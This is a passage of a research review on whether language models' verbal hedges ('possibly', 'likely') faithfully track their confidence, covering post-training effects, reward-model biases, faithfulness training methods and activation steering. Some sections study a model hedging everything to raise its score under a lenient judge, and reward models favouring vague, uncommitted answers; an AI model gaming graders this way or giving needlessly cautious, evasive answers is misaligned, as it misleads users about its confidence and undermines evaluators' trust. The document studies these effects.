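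The study's prompt asks the model to convey its level of uncertainty and then adds "Provide only your hedged answer", so the study does not measure spontaneous hedging. A model that is sure of an answer can hardly follow this prompt without adding a needless hedge. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, even though all its samples gave the same answer. The prompt alone may explain that hedge, in which case it does not show what the model would write to an ordinary user. Yona and colleagues avoided the problem by asking for a hedge only if the model was uncertain, and they still found a weak match between the model's hedges and its uncertainty.

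Liu and Cohan's measure of confidence could also have made the values look closer together than they are. They compared whole sentences, including the hedges, with the samples. A judge may decide that "It is possibly a wren" does not contradict the sample "It is a dunnock", although "It is a wren" clearly does. That would raise the confidence score of the weakest hedges. The judge agreed closely with human annotators, but they followed the same instructions and could have made the same choice.

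Liu and Cohan also tried a prompt adapted from *MetaFaith* on four models, and it made the hedges harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the standard deviation of the values fell from 29% to 13% of the mean. This adds to the suspicion that such prompts improve faithfulness scores partly by changing the overall amount of hedging.

### What models take probability words to mean

A model could also hedge badly because it interprets the words differently than people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models what probability, from 0 to 100, each of 11 expressions describes, and compared the replies with averages from 20 earlier studies of people.

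The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did and gave most of them slightly higher numbers. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. Some people tend to take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50, so a model that writes "possible" for a probability of 0.51 will sound to many readers less sure than it is. The 14-point difference would account for only a small part of the gap between "possibly" and 0.97.

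Petridis and colleagues also checked whether each model converted between numbers and words consistently. They gave the model a number, asked for a word that fits, and then asked in a separate conversation what number the word stands for. If a model turned 80 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, the error was 5. The average error was 4.5 for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models had errors above 25, which is worse than always answering 50.

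So the strongest models give these words stable meanings when asked to define them, but they may use them differently in answers. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied that use by checking hedges against correct answers. They built a dictionary of 115 hedges from psychological research, with values such as 0.50 for "tossup" and 0.99 for "definite". They then prompted GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 to use hedges from the list and scored each answer by averaging the values of its hedges.

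The dictionary's human values predicted errors better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset. For GPT-4o on school science questions, their AUROC was 5.6 percentage points higher than that of semantic entropy, even though they need only one answer rather than many samples. But for GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, the AUROC was below 0.5, so answers that sounded surer were, if anything, more often wrong.

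Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with values fitted to each model. For every answer, let *z* be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *c* be the average value of its hedges. Their method, VOCAL, chooses the values that minimise the average of

$$-z\log c - (1-z)\log(1-c).$$

If every answer contains exactly one hedge, the best value for each hedge is the share of answers containing it that were right. Rare hedges appear in too few answers for a reliable estimate, so the method also pulls hedges with similar meanings toward similar values.

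Refitting can raise the AUROC when a model's hedges rank differently from the human dictionary. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model uses "possible" in 100 answers, of which 85 are right, and "likely" in another 100, of which 70 are right. The human dictionary ranks "likely" higher, which gives an AUROC of 0.39. The refitted values are 0.85 for "possible" and 0.70 for "likely", which reverse the order and raise the AUROC to 0.61. If the model had used the words in the human order, refitting would have improved calibration but left the AUROC unchanged.

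With refitted values, the hedges in a single answer predicted errors better than other methods that use one answer, and about as well as methods that need many samples. Some hedges that look uninformative to people are therefore informative, but models use them differently than people do. Duan and colleagues found, for instance, that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. The refitted values may not carry over between subjects, however. Qwen3-32B's "possibly" corresponded to a confidence of 0.50 on obscure people and works and 0.86 on school science, so no single value would fit both. Refitting also relies on answers that the researchers had prompted the models to hedge, so it doesn't show how informative an unprompted "possibly" is.

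### Audience, subject and stakes

If hedges follow confidence only loosely, they may depend on the social setting instead, as politeness theory predicts for people. Ulmer and colleagues put the same 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and gave the models different roles. In the neutral setting, most models expressed uncertainty in words alone, in numbers alone or not at all. In strict hierarchies, such as citizen and monarch, models almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers.

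The roles also changed how well the wording predicted correct answers. Depending on the model and the role, the results ranged from strengthening words only on right answers and weakening words only on wrong ones to the reverse. When models stated their confidence as a number, the calibration error reached 44%.

The role prompts used by Ulmer and colleagues come closest to testing the effect of status, but the roles differed in more than status. The employee in one prompt wants to impress a boss, and the suspect in another wants to dispel an interrogator's suspicion. A model may hedge more because its character has such an aim, or because people in fiction hedge when they talk to monarchs. The model's confidence could also have changed between roles, since the study compared the hedges with whether answers were correct and did not measure how often sampled answers agreed in each role.

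Subject matter had a similar effect. When the same models answered exam questions, the form and accuracy of their uncertainty varied widely between fields. Ulmer and colleagues also counted hedges and other markers of certainty in collections of news, books, online comments and scientific papers. Expressions common in these collections tended to be common in the models' replies, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between 0.33 and 0.53. The models may therefore use some hedges because they were common in the training text, though nobody outside the companies knows whether that text included these collections.

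Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, varied the stakes while keeping the probabilities fixed. They gave nine models a list of 100 risk estimates from an imaginary forecasting system and asked them to choose the phrase that best matched the estimates from seven options, ranging from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". They presented the same numbers as estimates about a catastrophic flood, a cancer diagnosis, a severe drug reaction, a bet, a restaurant or a chance to see the northern lights.

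Higher stakes did not shift the nine models' choice of phrase in any consistent direction. The strongest model, GPT-5.4, used one phrase for each level of probability, almost regardless of context. Its use of these phrases was also close to the values that experts assign to them, with an average error of 0.08. A recent model can thus put a probability into suitable words when the numbers are in the prompt. If its hedges are still poor in ordinary answers, it probably has trouble reading its own uncertainty or deciding whether to mention it.

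The models did worse when they had to describe how certain the forecast itself was. All nine mostly chose moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates. The standard deviation of the underlying distribution never exceeded about 0.07, so no forecast was very uncertain. This looks like a habit of unjustified caution in wording. It might also be sensible restraint, because the models had no standard for how narrow a forecast must be to count as "highly certain".

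These prompts don't include anyone whose feelings a model could spare. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues mention related work by Jackson and others, who found that models were less likely to explain a probability at all when the situation was severe or the user sounded anxious. That would be a reaction to mood, but it affects whether models answer, and the work doesn't show that they hedge more when they do.

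No study seems to have tested politeness directly. Such a test would change only the audience or how unwelcome the answer is, and measure both the hedge and the sampling agreement. It would also need to count softening that uses no probability words. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists strategies that could help, including vagueness ("I kind of disagree").

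### Where weak tracking could come from

The large errors that Liu and Cohan found across datasets count against the view that hedges are simply honest reports of confidence, even after some allowance for their prompt and their way of measuring confidence. If hedges were honest reports, a model would use the same hedge for roughly the same confidence from one subject to the next, at least in its own vocabulary. The errors don't show that post-training caused the problem, because all 13 models had been through post-training and the study had no models without it for comparison. Hedges copied from human text could show the same pattern.

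*MetaFaith* includes two base models, but the results depend on the measure. With the best simple prompts, adjusted faithfulness scores were slightly higher after post-training, rising from 0.58 to 0.61 for Qwen2.5 7B and from 0.53 to 0.60 for Llama 3.1 8B. If post-training had replaced honest hedges with habitual ones, the scores should have fallen, although a model can also raise its score by hedging everything. Hedging everything would not raise the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence, which for Llama was 0.65 in the base model and −0.09 after post-training. For Qwen it was close to zero in both.

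## Comparisons of models before and after post-training

Researchers have to compare a model with its base model to find out whether post-training put a hedge into its prose. The first such comparisons, in 2022 and 2023, looked at token confidence. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that a model trained on human preferences looked poorly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, although adjusting the temperature corrected most of the miscalibration. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 showed that the base model's option probabilities closely matched its accuracy on an exam-style test, while the post-trained model's did not. Also in 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that several models trained on human feedback were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers read it from token probabilities. None of these studies counted hedges in ordinary replies.

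### Stated confidence before and after instruction tuning

Zhang and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. On eight classification tasks, each model chose an answer and stated its confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared that number with the model's token confidence on the same question.

| Average over models and tasks | Base | Instruction-tuned |
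|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated and token confidence | 0.118 | 0.172 |
| Distance between stated and token confidence | 0.241 | 0.271 |
| ECE of stated confidence | 0.191 | 0.287 |

Both correlations were weak, and the difference between them narrowly missed statistical significance, but the difference in ECE was clear. Instruction-tuned models often stated higher confidence, and their stated confidence was further from their accuracy.

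The link between the two kinds of confidence looks stronger in averages. When Zhang and colleagues plotted one point for each combination of task, model and prompt, the correlation was 0.48 across all points, 0.26 among base models and almost exactly zero among instruction-tuned models. Much of the overall correlation therefore came from instruction-tuned models scoring higher than base models on both measures.

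A correlation can also fall simply because the scores have little room to vary. Suppose a model's stated confidence equals its token confidence plus an independent reporting error. If *σ* is the standard deviation of the token confidence and *τ* that of the error, the correlation between the two scores is

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \tau^2}}.$$

With *σ* = 0.20 and *τ* = 0.10, the correlation is 0.89. If training then pushes nearly every token score toward 1, so that *σ* shrinks to 0.02, the correlation drops to 0.20, even though the model reports its confidence as precisely as before.

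The data fit this explanation. In base models, the correlation tended to rise with size. In instruction-tuned models it levelled off or fell, and the larger ones often had token probabilities close to 1. When Zhang and colleagues used regression to predict how well the two scores agreed, the averages and spreads of the scores mattered more than the model's family, version or type of training. This doesn't rule out an effect of instruction tuning. If tuning lowers agreement by narrowing the spread of the scores, a regression that holds the spread constant removes part of tuning's effect. Zhang and colleagues call their analysis diagnostic rather than causal. A low correlation in a post-trained model is thus poor evidence that its words no longer reflect its confidence. The higher ECE is harder to explain this way, since ECE compares stated confidence with accuracy.

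Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) made a closer comparison in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, pairing three base models with their instruction-tuned versions. They took the option with the highest likelihood as the model's answer, then asked the model in a second prompt for the probability that this answer was correct. They also computed the entropy over the options, scaled from 0 (one option has all the probability) to 1 (all options are equally likely). The table shows five of their nine comparisons. ARC-Easy consists of grade-school science questions, and CommonsenseQA tests everyday knowledge.

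| Model and test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Entropy over options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 82.2% → 82.2% | 49.2% → 90.4% | 0.188 → 0.173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 64.1% → 68.4% | 48.2% → 91.8% | 0.608 → 0.457 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 70.8% → 75.9% | 46.8% → 91.1% | 0.362 → 0.216 |
| Mistral 7B, CommonsenseQA | 57.4% → 69.2% | 47.9% → 92.2% | 0.736 → 0.268 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 71.8% → 71.7% | 59.8% → 68.7% | 0.430 → 0.131 |

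In all nine comparisons, stated confidence rose and entropy fell. Accuracy rose by several points in some cases and barely changed in others, so better answers cannot explain the whole change. On ARC-Easy, for example, Llama's stated confidence nearly doubled, but its accuracy did not improve.

The ECE of the option probabilities rose in all nine comparisons, in line with the early reports. The ECE of stated confidence fell in six of them, whereas Zhang and colleagues found it higher after instruction tuning. Both results can be right, because the effect depends on how high the base model's stated confidence was. The base version of Llama had a stated confidence of 49% on ARC-Easy and an accuracy of 82%, so a large increase in stated confidence lowered its ECE from 0.330 to 0.085. Many of the smaller base models that Zhang and colleagues tested already had stated confidence of 8 or 10 out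 of 10, so their ECE could not fall in the same way.

Llama's stated confidence also barely changed from one test to another. The base version averaged between 47% and 49% confidence on all three, though its accuracy ranged from 64% to 82%. The tuned version averaged between 90% and 92%. On this evidence, instruction tuning raised the model's average confidence but did not make it respond better to the difficulty of the test.

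### What a base model's number is worth

Poor replies from the base model make these comparisons less reliable. Base models have not learned to follow instructions, so researchers usually put worked examples in the prompt to show them what a reply should look like. Zhang and colleagues gave their base models two such examples, but gave the instruction-tuned models a description of the format instead. The two groups therefore differed in their prompts as well as their training.

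When Zhang and colleagues varied the confidence scores in the examples, identical scores made a model's own scores cluster together, and very high scores pushed them up. Scores that were close but different worked best. A researcher who shows a base model two examples, each with a confidence of 9, may get many nines back and learn little about the model's confidence.

Ghosh and colleagues also dropped a planned comparison because the base models replied poorly, and the same problem weakened Kim and Kang's comparison. Post-trained models can fail too. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Mistral-7B-Instruct almost never produced a readable confidence number on three of five datasets under one of five wordings of the task. On movie reviews, only 0.2% of its replies contained one.

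Neither kind of model gives a neutral measure of confidence. Zhang and colleagues found that putting criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token confidence. Part of the rise after instruction tuning may therefore be a change in how the model responds to prompts.

### Which side of the conflict moved

The measurements above make it harder to infer from prose-only hedging that post-training added doubt to the prose, because they show that post-training raised the confidence expressed in numbers.

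Suppose, with invented figures, that a base model writes "It is possibly a wren" and states a confidence of 50%. After post-training, it writes the same sentence but states 90%. Training changed only the number, but a researcher who tests only the post-trained model sees a hedge beside a high number and wrongly concludes that training added the hedge. If the model is right about 50% of the time on such questions, the hedge also reflects its accuracy better than the 90% figure does.

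The same could happen with token confidence, since entropy over the options fell in every pair that Proskurina and colleagues tested. Sampling agreement may also be affected. When they had each model write five explanations for its answer to each question, the explanations were more alike after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. This held on CommonsenseQA even when they matched the length of the explanations and included only questions where both versions chose the same answer. More similar wording doesn't necessarily mean more agreement about the answer, but it is a reason to be careful about treating repeated samples as independent.

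A supporter of the inference can reply that all these studies measured numbers and options, while the dispute is about prose. Post-training uses many kinds of examples, so it could make a model more likely to commit to an answer when a prompt lists four options and more likely to add caveats when someone asks an open question in conversation. Only a count of hedges in prose can settle whether this happens.

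### Counting hedges in prose

*Relying on the Unreliable* contains such a count for models that were current in 2023. The researchers gave exam questions to three models from the GPT-3 family: a base model, one with supervised finetuning, and one also trained with human feedback. They also compared Llama 2 base models with their chat versions. Most prompts asked the model to express its certainty. The researchers sorted these expressions into "weakeners", such as "I'm not sure", and "strengtheners", such as "I'm certain".

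The base models and the finetuned GPT-3 model used more weakeners than strengtheners, but after training on human feedback, strengtheners were more common. This is the opposite of what we would expect if preference training had made the models hedge needlessly in prose.

The balance could have changed because the models used more strengtheners, fewer weakeners, or both. The prompts asked for expressions of certainty, so the count does not measure how often the models would have hedged unprompted. The models are several generations old, and preference training has changed since then.

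The same study tested nine post-trained GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models and found that their hedges were still informative. Answers with a strengthener were right 53% of the time and answers with a weakener 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the difference between the two groups may reflect how hard the questions were, but the weakeners were still a useful warning.

The GPT-3 and Llama 2 counts are evidence against the claim that post-training adds hedges. The best evidence that it makes hedges less informative comes from the Llama model in *MetaFaith*, where the link between average decisiveness and average confidence disappeared after post-training. The two results are compatible, because post-training could remove some hedges and make the remaining ones less informative.

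### What preference training rewards

Preference training usually starts with people choosing the better of two replies. A reward model learns from these choices to score replies, and the assistant then learns to write replies that score highly. If the choices or the scores favor a particular style, the assistant is likely to adopt it.

*Relying on the Unreliable* looked for such a bias in four collections of preference data. Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the chosen ones. The difference is small, and it may have arisen because hedged replies contained more mistakes rather than because annotators disliked hedging.

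A reward model trained on these collections showed a much larger gap. The researchers used it to score replies to questions about capital cities. Plain statements averaged 4.03, replies that opened with a strengthener averaged 0.82, and replies that opened with a weakener averaged −1.86.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested whether the problem persists in newer reward models. They used five, including the one that led a standard ranking at the time. For each question, they compared a plain answer ("The answer is…") with the same answer after "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They argue that a reward model able to judge the answers should rank the four possible replies in this order:

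1. right and plain
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and plain

All five reward models broke this order by scoring plain wrong answers above hedged wrong ones. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The answer stayed the same in each comparison, so worse content cannot explain the penalty for hedging.

The penalty also seems largely separate from the reward models' judgment of the answer. Fein and colleagues worked out how a hedge typically changed a reward model's internal activity and removed that component before computing the score. The reward models then gave higher scores to plain answers on questions they had judged correctly and to hedged answers on questions they had got wrong. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%.

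How much a penalty of this kind changes an assistant depends on how strongly training acts on it. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, give an approximation for a small step of reinforcement learning. If *a* and *b* are two replies to the same question, with rewards *r*ₐ and *r*_b, then

$$\frac{\pi'(a)}{\pi'(b)} = \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(b)}\;e^{\eta\,(r_a - r_b)},$$

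where *π* is the probability of a reply before the step, *π*′ is the probability after it, and *η* is the size of the step.

Suppose a model writes "It is possibly a wren" 30% of the time and "It is a wren" 70% of the time. If hedging lowers the reward by one point and *η* is 1, the hedged sentence drops to about 14%. If hedging raises the reward by one point, it rises to about 54%. The model names the wren every time. So training can make a model hedge more or less often without changing its answer, depending on whether hedging raises or lowers the reward.

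Fein and colleagues measured penalties in openly available reward models that push toward fewer hedges, which fits the 2023 counts. However, they did not train any assistants with these reward models, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the ones they use.

### Pressures toward caution

Reward models can still encourage a less obvious kind of caution. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested vague answers, which they define as answers that make many general claims instead of a few specific ones. In one example about exercise, the specific answer mentions visceral fat, inflammation and diabetes, while the vague one says only that exercise helps with weight and supports health.

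Bharadwaj and colleagues used a language model to make answers to 100 questions, mostly about language technology, vaguer without changing much else. Four reward models favored the vague versions much more often than people did, and disagreed with the majority of three human judges in over half of the comparisons. Three commercial models used as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also favored vagueness more than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that annotators may penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove wrong.

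These vague answers may contain no hedges. A model under this pressure might replace "It is possibly a wren" with "Several small brown birds visit English gardens." A count of words like "possibly" would show less hedging, although the second sentence commits the model to less. Studies that count only hedge words could therefore miss caution that post-training has added.

Preference data can also reward ordinary hedges by accident. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) used 1,000 pairs of replies as a control in experiments on reward models and harmful advice. The chosen replies contained more hedge words than the rejected ones, 6.05 on average against 4.43. The paper suggests that this imbalance may explain why the reward model trained on these pairs still preferred the harmful reply in 9.5% of test cases, since the harmful replies in the test contained more hedges on average. The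 cause is uncertain because the chosen replies were also longer.

Some automatic judges create a stronger incentive. If a judge deducts points for false claims but lets a false claim pass when it contains "possibly", a model can raise its score by hedging everything. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, includes a safeguard against this. It counts words such as "possibly", "perhaps" and "seems", allows a number that depends on the length of the description, and multiplies the reward by

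$$e^{-0.1 k}$$

for *k* hedges above the allowance. One extra hedge costs about 10% of the reward, and five cost about 39%. The free allowance is there because some uncertainty is natural in a long description. The safeguard is not evidence that most assistants hedge too much, but it addresses a plausible way for trained hedging to arise: a model learns to write "possibly" because the word protects its score.

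In the first version of its Model Spec, from 2024, OpenAI ranked outcomes in the same order as Fein and colleagues do, placing no answer between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one. In its constitution for Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and treats unnecessary caveats as a fault. If training achieved these aims, hedges would be informative. The guidelines suggest that a habit of empty hedging would be a side effect of the companies' training methods rather than a goal.

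### Training that changes the hedge and mostly keeps the answer

Step 4 of the inference assumes that post-training can change a model's hedges without changing what it would answer. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, trains an already post-trained model on its own answers.

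1. The model answers each question ten times, with the usual randomness.
2. The researchers measure what share of the other nine answers agrees with each answer.
3. They convert that share into a phrase, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 or "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90.
4. A second model works the phrase into the answer.
5. The first model then trains on the hedged answers.

In the bird example, nine answers are "wren" and one is "dunnock". Each "wren" matches eight of the other nine answers, a share of 0.89, so it becomes "It is very likely a wren". The "dunnock" matches none, so it becomes "It is impossible that it is a dunnock". This is a strange reply to a question, but keeping it in the data preserves the proportions, so a model that learned the data perfectly would still name the dunnock one time in ten.

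For OLMo 2 13B, an open model, the adjusted faithfulness score on questions about obscure people and works rose from 0.52 to 0.78. Asking the original model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. Accuracy fell from 23.6% to 21.9% on these questions, and by 3.3 and 0.4 percentage points on two other sets. The mix of answers the model gave when sampled repeatedly hardly changed, judging by a comparison with two separate sets of samples from the original model.

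The score of 0.78 is only slightly above the 0.75 that a constant hedge with a decisiveness of 0.5 would get. But the trained model did vary its hedges, using "impossible" in 34% of its answers, "somewhat doubtful" in 16% and "very likely" in 7.5%. Over half of its answers included "impossible" or "almost impossible", which is reasonable for a model that gets fewer than a quarter of these questions right.

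Eikema and colleagues also repeated the training with a different set of phrases, such as "maybe" and "good chance", and got a score of 0.80. The model learned whichever phrases the researchers chose. This suggests that the same procedure could teach a model to attach hedges at random, although they didn't try it.

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, separated the model's confidence from its wording. In the first stage, the model learns to give each sentence of its reply a number that matches its sampling agreement. It also predicts how well its numbers will match. Replies with above-average matches count for more in training if this prediction is accurate. The extra weight is

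$$1 + \bigl[1 - (F_{\text{pred}} - F_{\text{gold}})^2\bigr],$$

where *F*_pred is the share of sentences that the model expects to match and *F*_gold is the actual share. If the model predicts 0.8 and the true figure is 0.5, the weight is 1.91. A perfect prediction gives 2. In the second stage, another language model rewrites the reply and turns the numbers into suitable hedges.

Liu and colleagues tested the result on ten datasets with a revised faithfulness score. For Qwen3-8B, the final prose scored 0.83, up from 0.54 for the original model, and accuracy was 0.57, up from 0.55. The numbers scored 0.83 after reinforcement learning with the extra weight and 0.51 after reinforcement learning without it. Even with a prompt designed to improve their hedging, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, so post-training had not given these larger models as close a match between words and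 samples.

When Liu and colleagues applied Faithful Uncertainty Tuning to Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.38, a much larger loss than Eikema and colleagues found with OLMo. Teaching a model to hedge can therefore change its answers too. Liu and colleagues' own method does not isolate the effect of learning to hedge either, because its reward includes correctness. With that method, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.31 to 0.41. The rewriting model produces the final hedges, so they show that a system can word its confidence well, but not that the first model has learned to do so.

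Guo and colleagues trained a model to state its confidence by giving it a reward of 2*p* − *p*² for a right answer and −*p*² for a wrong one, where *p* is the stated confidence. If the model's true probability of being right is *q*, its expected reward is

$$q(2p - p^2) - (1-q)p^2 = 2pq - p^2,$$

which is highest when *p* = *q*. An honest number is therefore the best policy. The ECE of stated confidence fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy changed only from 0.345 to 0.358.

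In a second experiment, they trained a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning seemed unreliable, which is close to training it to hedge. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer earned 0 points with the marker and −2 without it. Using the marker pays if

$$3.5q > 5q - 2(1-q),$$

which means whenever *q* is below about 0.57. After training, 59% of the wrong answers came with the marker, up from 38%. Accuracy also rose, from 18% to 29%, partly because the original model often failed to finish with an answer in the required form.

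The marker is informative because a right answer loses 1.5 points for carrying it. Without that penalty, a right answer would earn 5 points with or without the marker, and a wrong answer would still score better with it. The best policy would then be to use the marker in every reply, even when the model is 97% sure.

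## Evidence from model internals and from the choices models make

Post-training can add a hedge to an answer without changing the answer. This would be easier to understand if the network represented its wording and its uncertainty separately. Researchers can look for this separation in the network's activations, the numbers it computes between the prompt and the next token. They can also let a model choose whether to answer or pass, and check which expression of confidence matches its choice.

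### A direction for hedging

At each layer, a network represents a token as a list of several thousand numbers, which we can treat as a point in space. If hedging corresponds to a direction in that space, moving the point along it should make the model hedge more. Ji, Yu and colleagues found such a direction in three post-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, 2025).

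1. The model answers each question several times, with a prompt that invites it to express uncertainty.
2. A larger model rates how much doubt each answer expresses, and the researchers average the ratings for each question.
3. They pick the questions with the highest and lowest averages and record the activations at the last token of each question, just before the answer begins.
4. In each layer, they subtract the average activations for the plainly answered questions from the average for the hedged ones, and scale the difference to length 1.
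5. While the model answers other questions, they add a multiple of this difference to its activations.

If $\bar h$ stands for average activations, the direction *r* and the change to the activations *h* are

$$r = \frac{\bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{hedged}} - \bar h_{\text{plain}} \rVert}, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha r.$$

In all three models, a positive *α* made the answers more hedged and a negative *α* made them plainer. A direction computed from general trivia questions also changed how much the models hedged on search queries and on questions about obscure people and works.

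The hedged questions were probably harder than the plain ones, so the direction may partly reflect difficulty as well as wording. Adding it changes how much the model hedges and may change other things too. When Ji and colleagues used it to make Llama 3.1 8B hedge more on answers that varied between samples, refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9% and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

To see how closely hedging follows uncertainty, the researchers compared the doubt expressed in a model's normal answers with semantic entropy, which measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. The table shows the correlations and, in brackets, the share of questions the model refused to answer.

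| Model | General trivia | Search queries | Obscure people and works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 (5.4%) | 0.38 (9.1%) | 0.05 (42.8%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.46 (1.9%) | 0.24 (6.1%) | 0.15 (15.4%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.57 (3.5%) | 0.31 (8.0%) | 0.08 (37.1%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.71 (0.9%) | 0.49 (3.5%) | 0.59 (14.0%) |

On obscure subjects, the doubt in Llama 3.1 8B's prose was almost unrelated (0.05) to the variation in its answers. Refusals could explain this result without the hedges being empty, though a supporter of the trained-hedging reading could take it as evidence that they are.

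### Why a strong hedge can come with low entropy

Suppose a model replies "I don't know" all ten times when asked about the brown garden bird. All the replies have the same meaning, so the entropy is zero, just as it is for ten replies of "wren". Entropy therefore doesn't distinguish a model that consistently gives an answer from one that consistently gives none. If five replies were "I don't know" and the other five named different birds, the entropy would be about 1.5.

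A consistent refusal is the strongest possible hedge but has the lowest possible entropy, and it is still honest if the model doesn't know the answer. Ji and colleagues call this mismatch an artifact of using entropy as a proxy for uncertainty.

A few such cases can greatly weaken a correlation. In an invented example, a model answers 50 questions plainly and consistently, with an expressed doubt of 0 and an entropy of 0. On another 25 it hedges and its answers vary, with a doubt of 0.5 and an entropy of 1.5. The correlation between doubt and entropy is 1. Adding 25 questions that it always refuses, with a doubt of 1 and an entropy of 0, lowers the correlation to 0.17, though every hedge is appropriate.

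In the three smaller models, the correlation is lower on the question sets with more refusals, as this explanation predicts. But Llama 3.1 70B refused more often on obscure subjects than on search queries and still had a higher correlation on the obscure subjects, so refusals are unlikely to be the only cause.

There is also a reason not to apply the table to "possibly X" at all. Ji and colleagues note that, without steering, the models rarely expressed doubt except by refusing. The correlations therefore mostly compare refusals with plain answers. The mismatch that worried the researchers was the plain wrong answer whose samples disagree, which is the reverse of prose-only hedging. Their correction adds the hedging direction in proportion to

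$$\max(0,\; \text{semantic uncertainty} - \text{expressed doubt}),$$

up to a fixed limit, so it can add a missing hedge but never remove a needless one. For Llama 3.1 8B on search queries, it reduced confidently worded wrong answers from 40.2% to 26.2% of replies. Random directions of similar strength reduced them to 35.2%, so part of the effect came from disturbing the network in any direction.

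### Puzzles in which doubt is correct

Nobody knows how much doubt a model ought to have about a factual question. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using short logic puzzles. In one, a pencil is in the red, the white or the blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. Two boxes remain possible, so "It might be" is right and "It is" is wrong. If the puzzle also rules out the red box, "It is" becomes right.

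Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received 300 puzzles of the uncertain kind and 150 of the certain kind in three formats. In prose, the model completed a sentence that began with the name of the object, and another model judged whether the result expressed certainty. In the abstention format, the model could say "I don't know". In the third format, it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as certain.

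The model consistently expressed certainty when the puzzle justified it. On the uncertain puzzles, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases when it answered in prose, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number.

These results are a counterexample to the third step of the inference, which assumes that the other formats show what the model believes. The model hedged correctly in prose on 86% of the uncertain puzzles and gave a 5 on 80% of them, so it must have done both on at least 66%. Those cases look exactly like prose-only hedging. A researcher who trusted the number, which is wrong in these cases, would dismiss a correct hedge as a habit.

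The prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question", so a model could honestly give a 5 because it is certain that the information doesn't settle the matter. That reading still doesn't support the inference, because the 5 would not express confidence that the pencil is in the blue box.

The cutoff does not explain the high figure either, because counting a 4 as certain could only have raised the share of wrongly certain numbers or left it unchanged. The cutoff does matter for the comparison between formats, because it treats a 4 as being as uncertain as a 1. The larger limits are that the study covers one small model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and that all the doubt comes from the wording of a puzzle. A model may handle missing information in a prompt better than gaps in its own knowledge.

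### Boosting the features behind "might"

Mazzaccara and colleagues then examined the model's internals using transcoders. These are simplified replacements for parts of a network, and they split its computation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features that were more active on one kind of puzzle and also made the next word more likely to be "might" or "could" rather than "is" or "did". They chose the 20 of these that contributed most to expressing uncertainty.

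Suppressing those 20 features on puzzles where the model had hedged correctly cut its correct hedges from 99% to 0%. Suppressing the top 20 features for certainty left certain answers at 100%. Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that certainty is the model's default, supported by many shared features, and that a small group of features overrides it when doubt is warranted. If the override is too weak, the model sounds certain.

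Boosting the uncertainty features on puzzles that the model had got wrong had very different effects in the three formats.

| Format | Strength of the boost | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 2.5 times | 32 of 34 |
| Abstention | 3 times | 30 of 82 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 3 times | 1 of 241 |

The features behind "might" also affect whether the model says "I don't know", but they hardly affect the number it gives. When the number was wrong, the model gave the token "5" an average probability of 0.95, so boosting these features was unlikely to change the answer.

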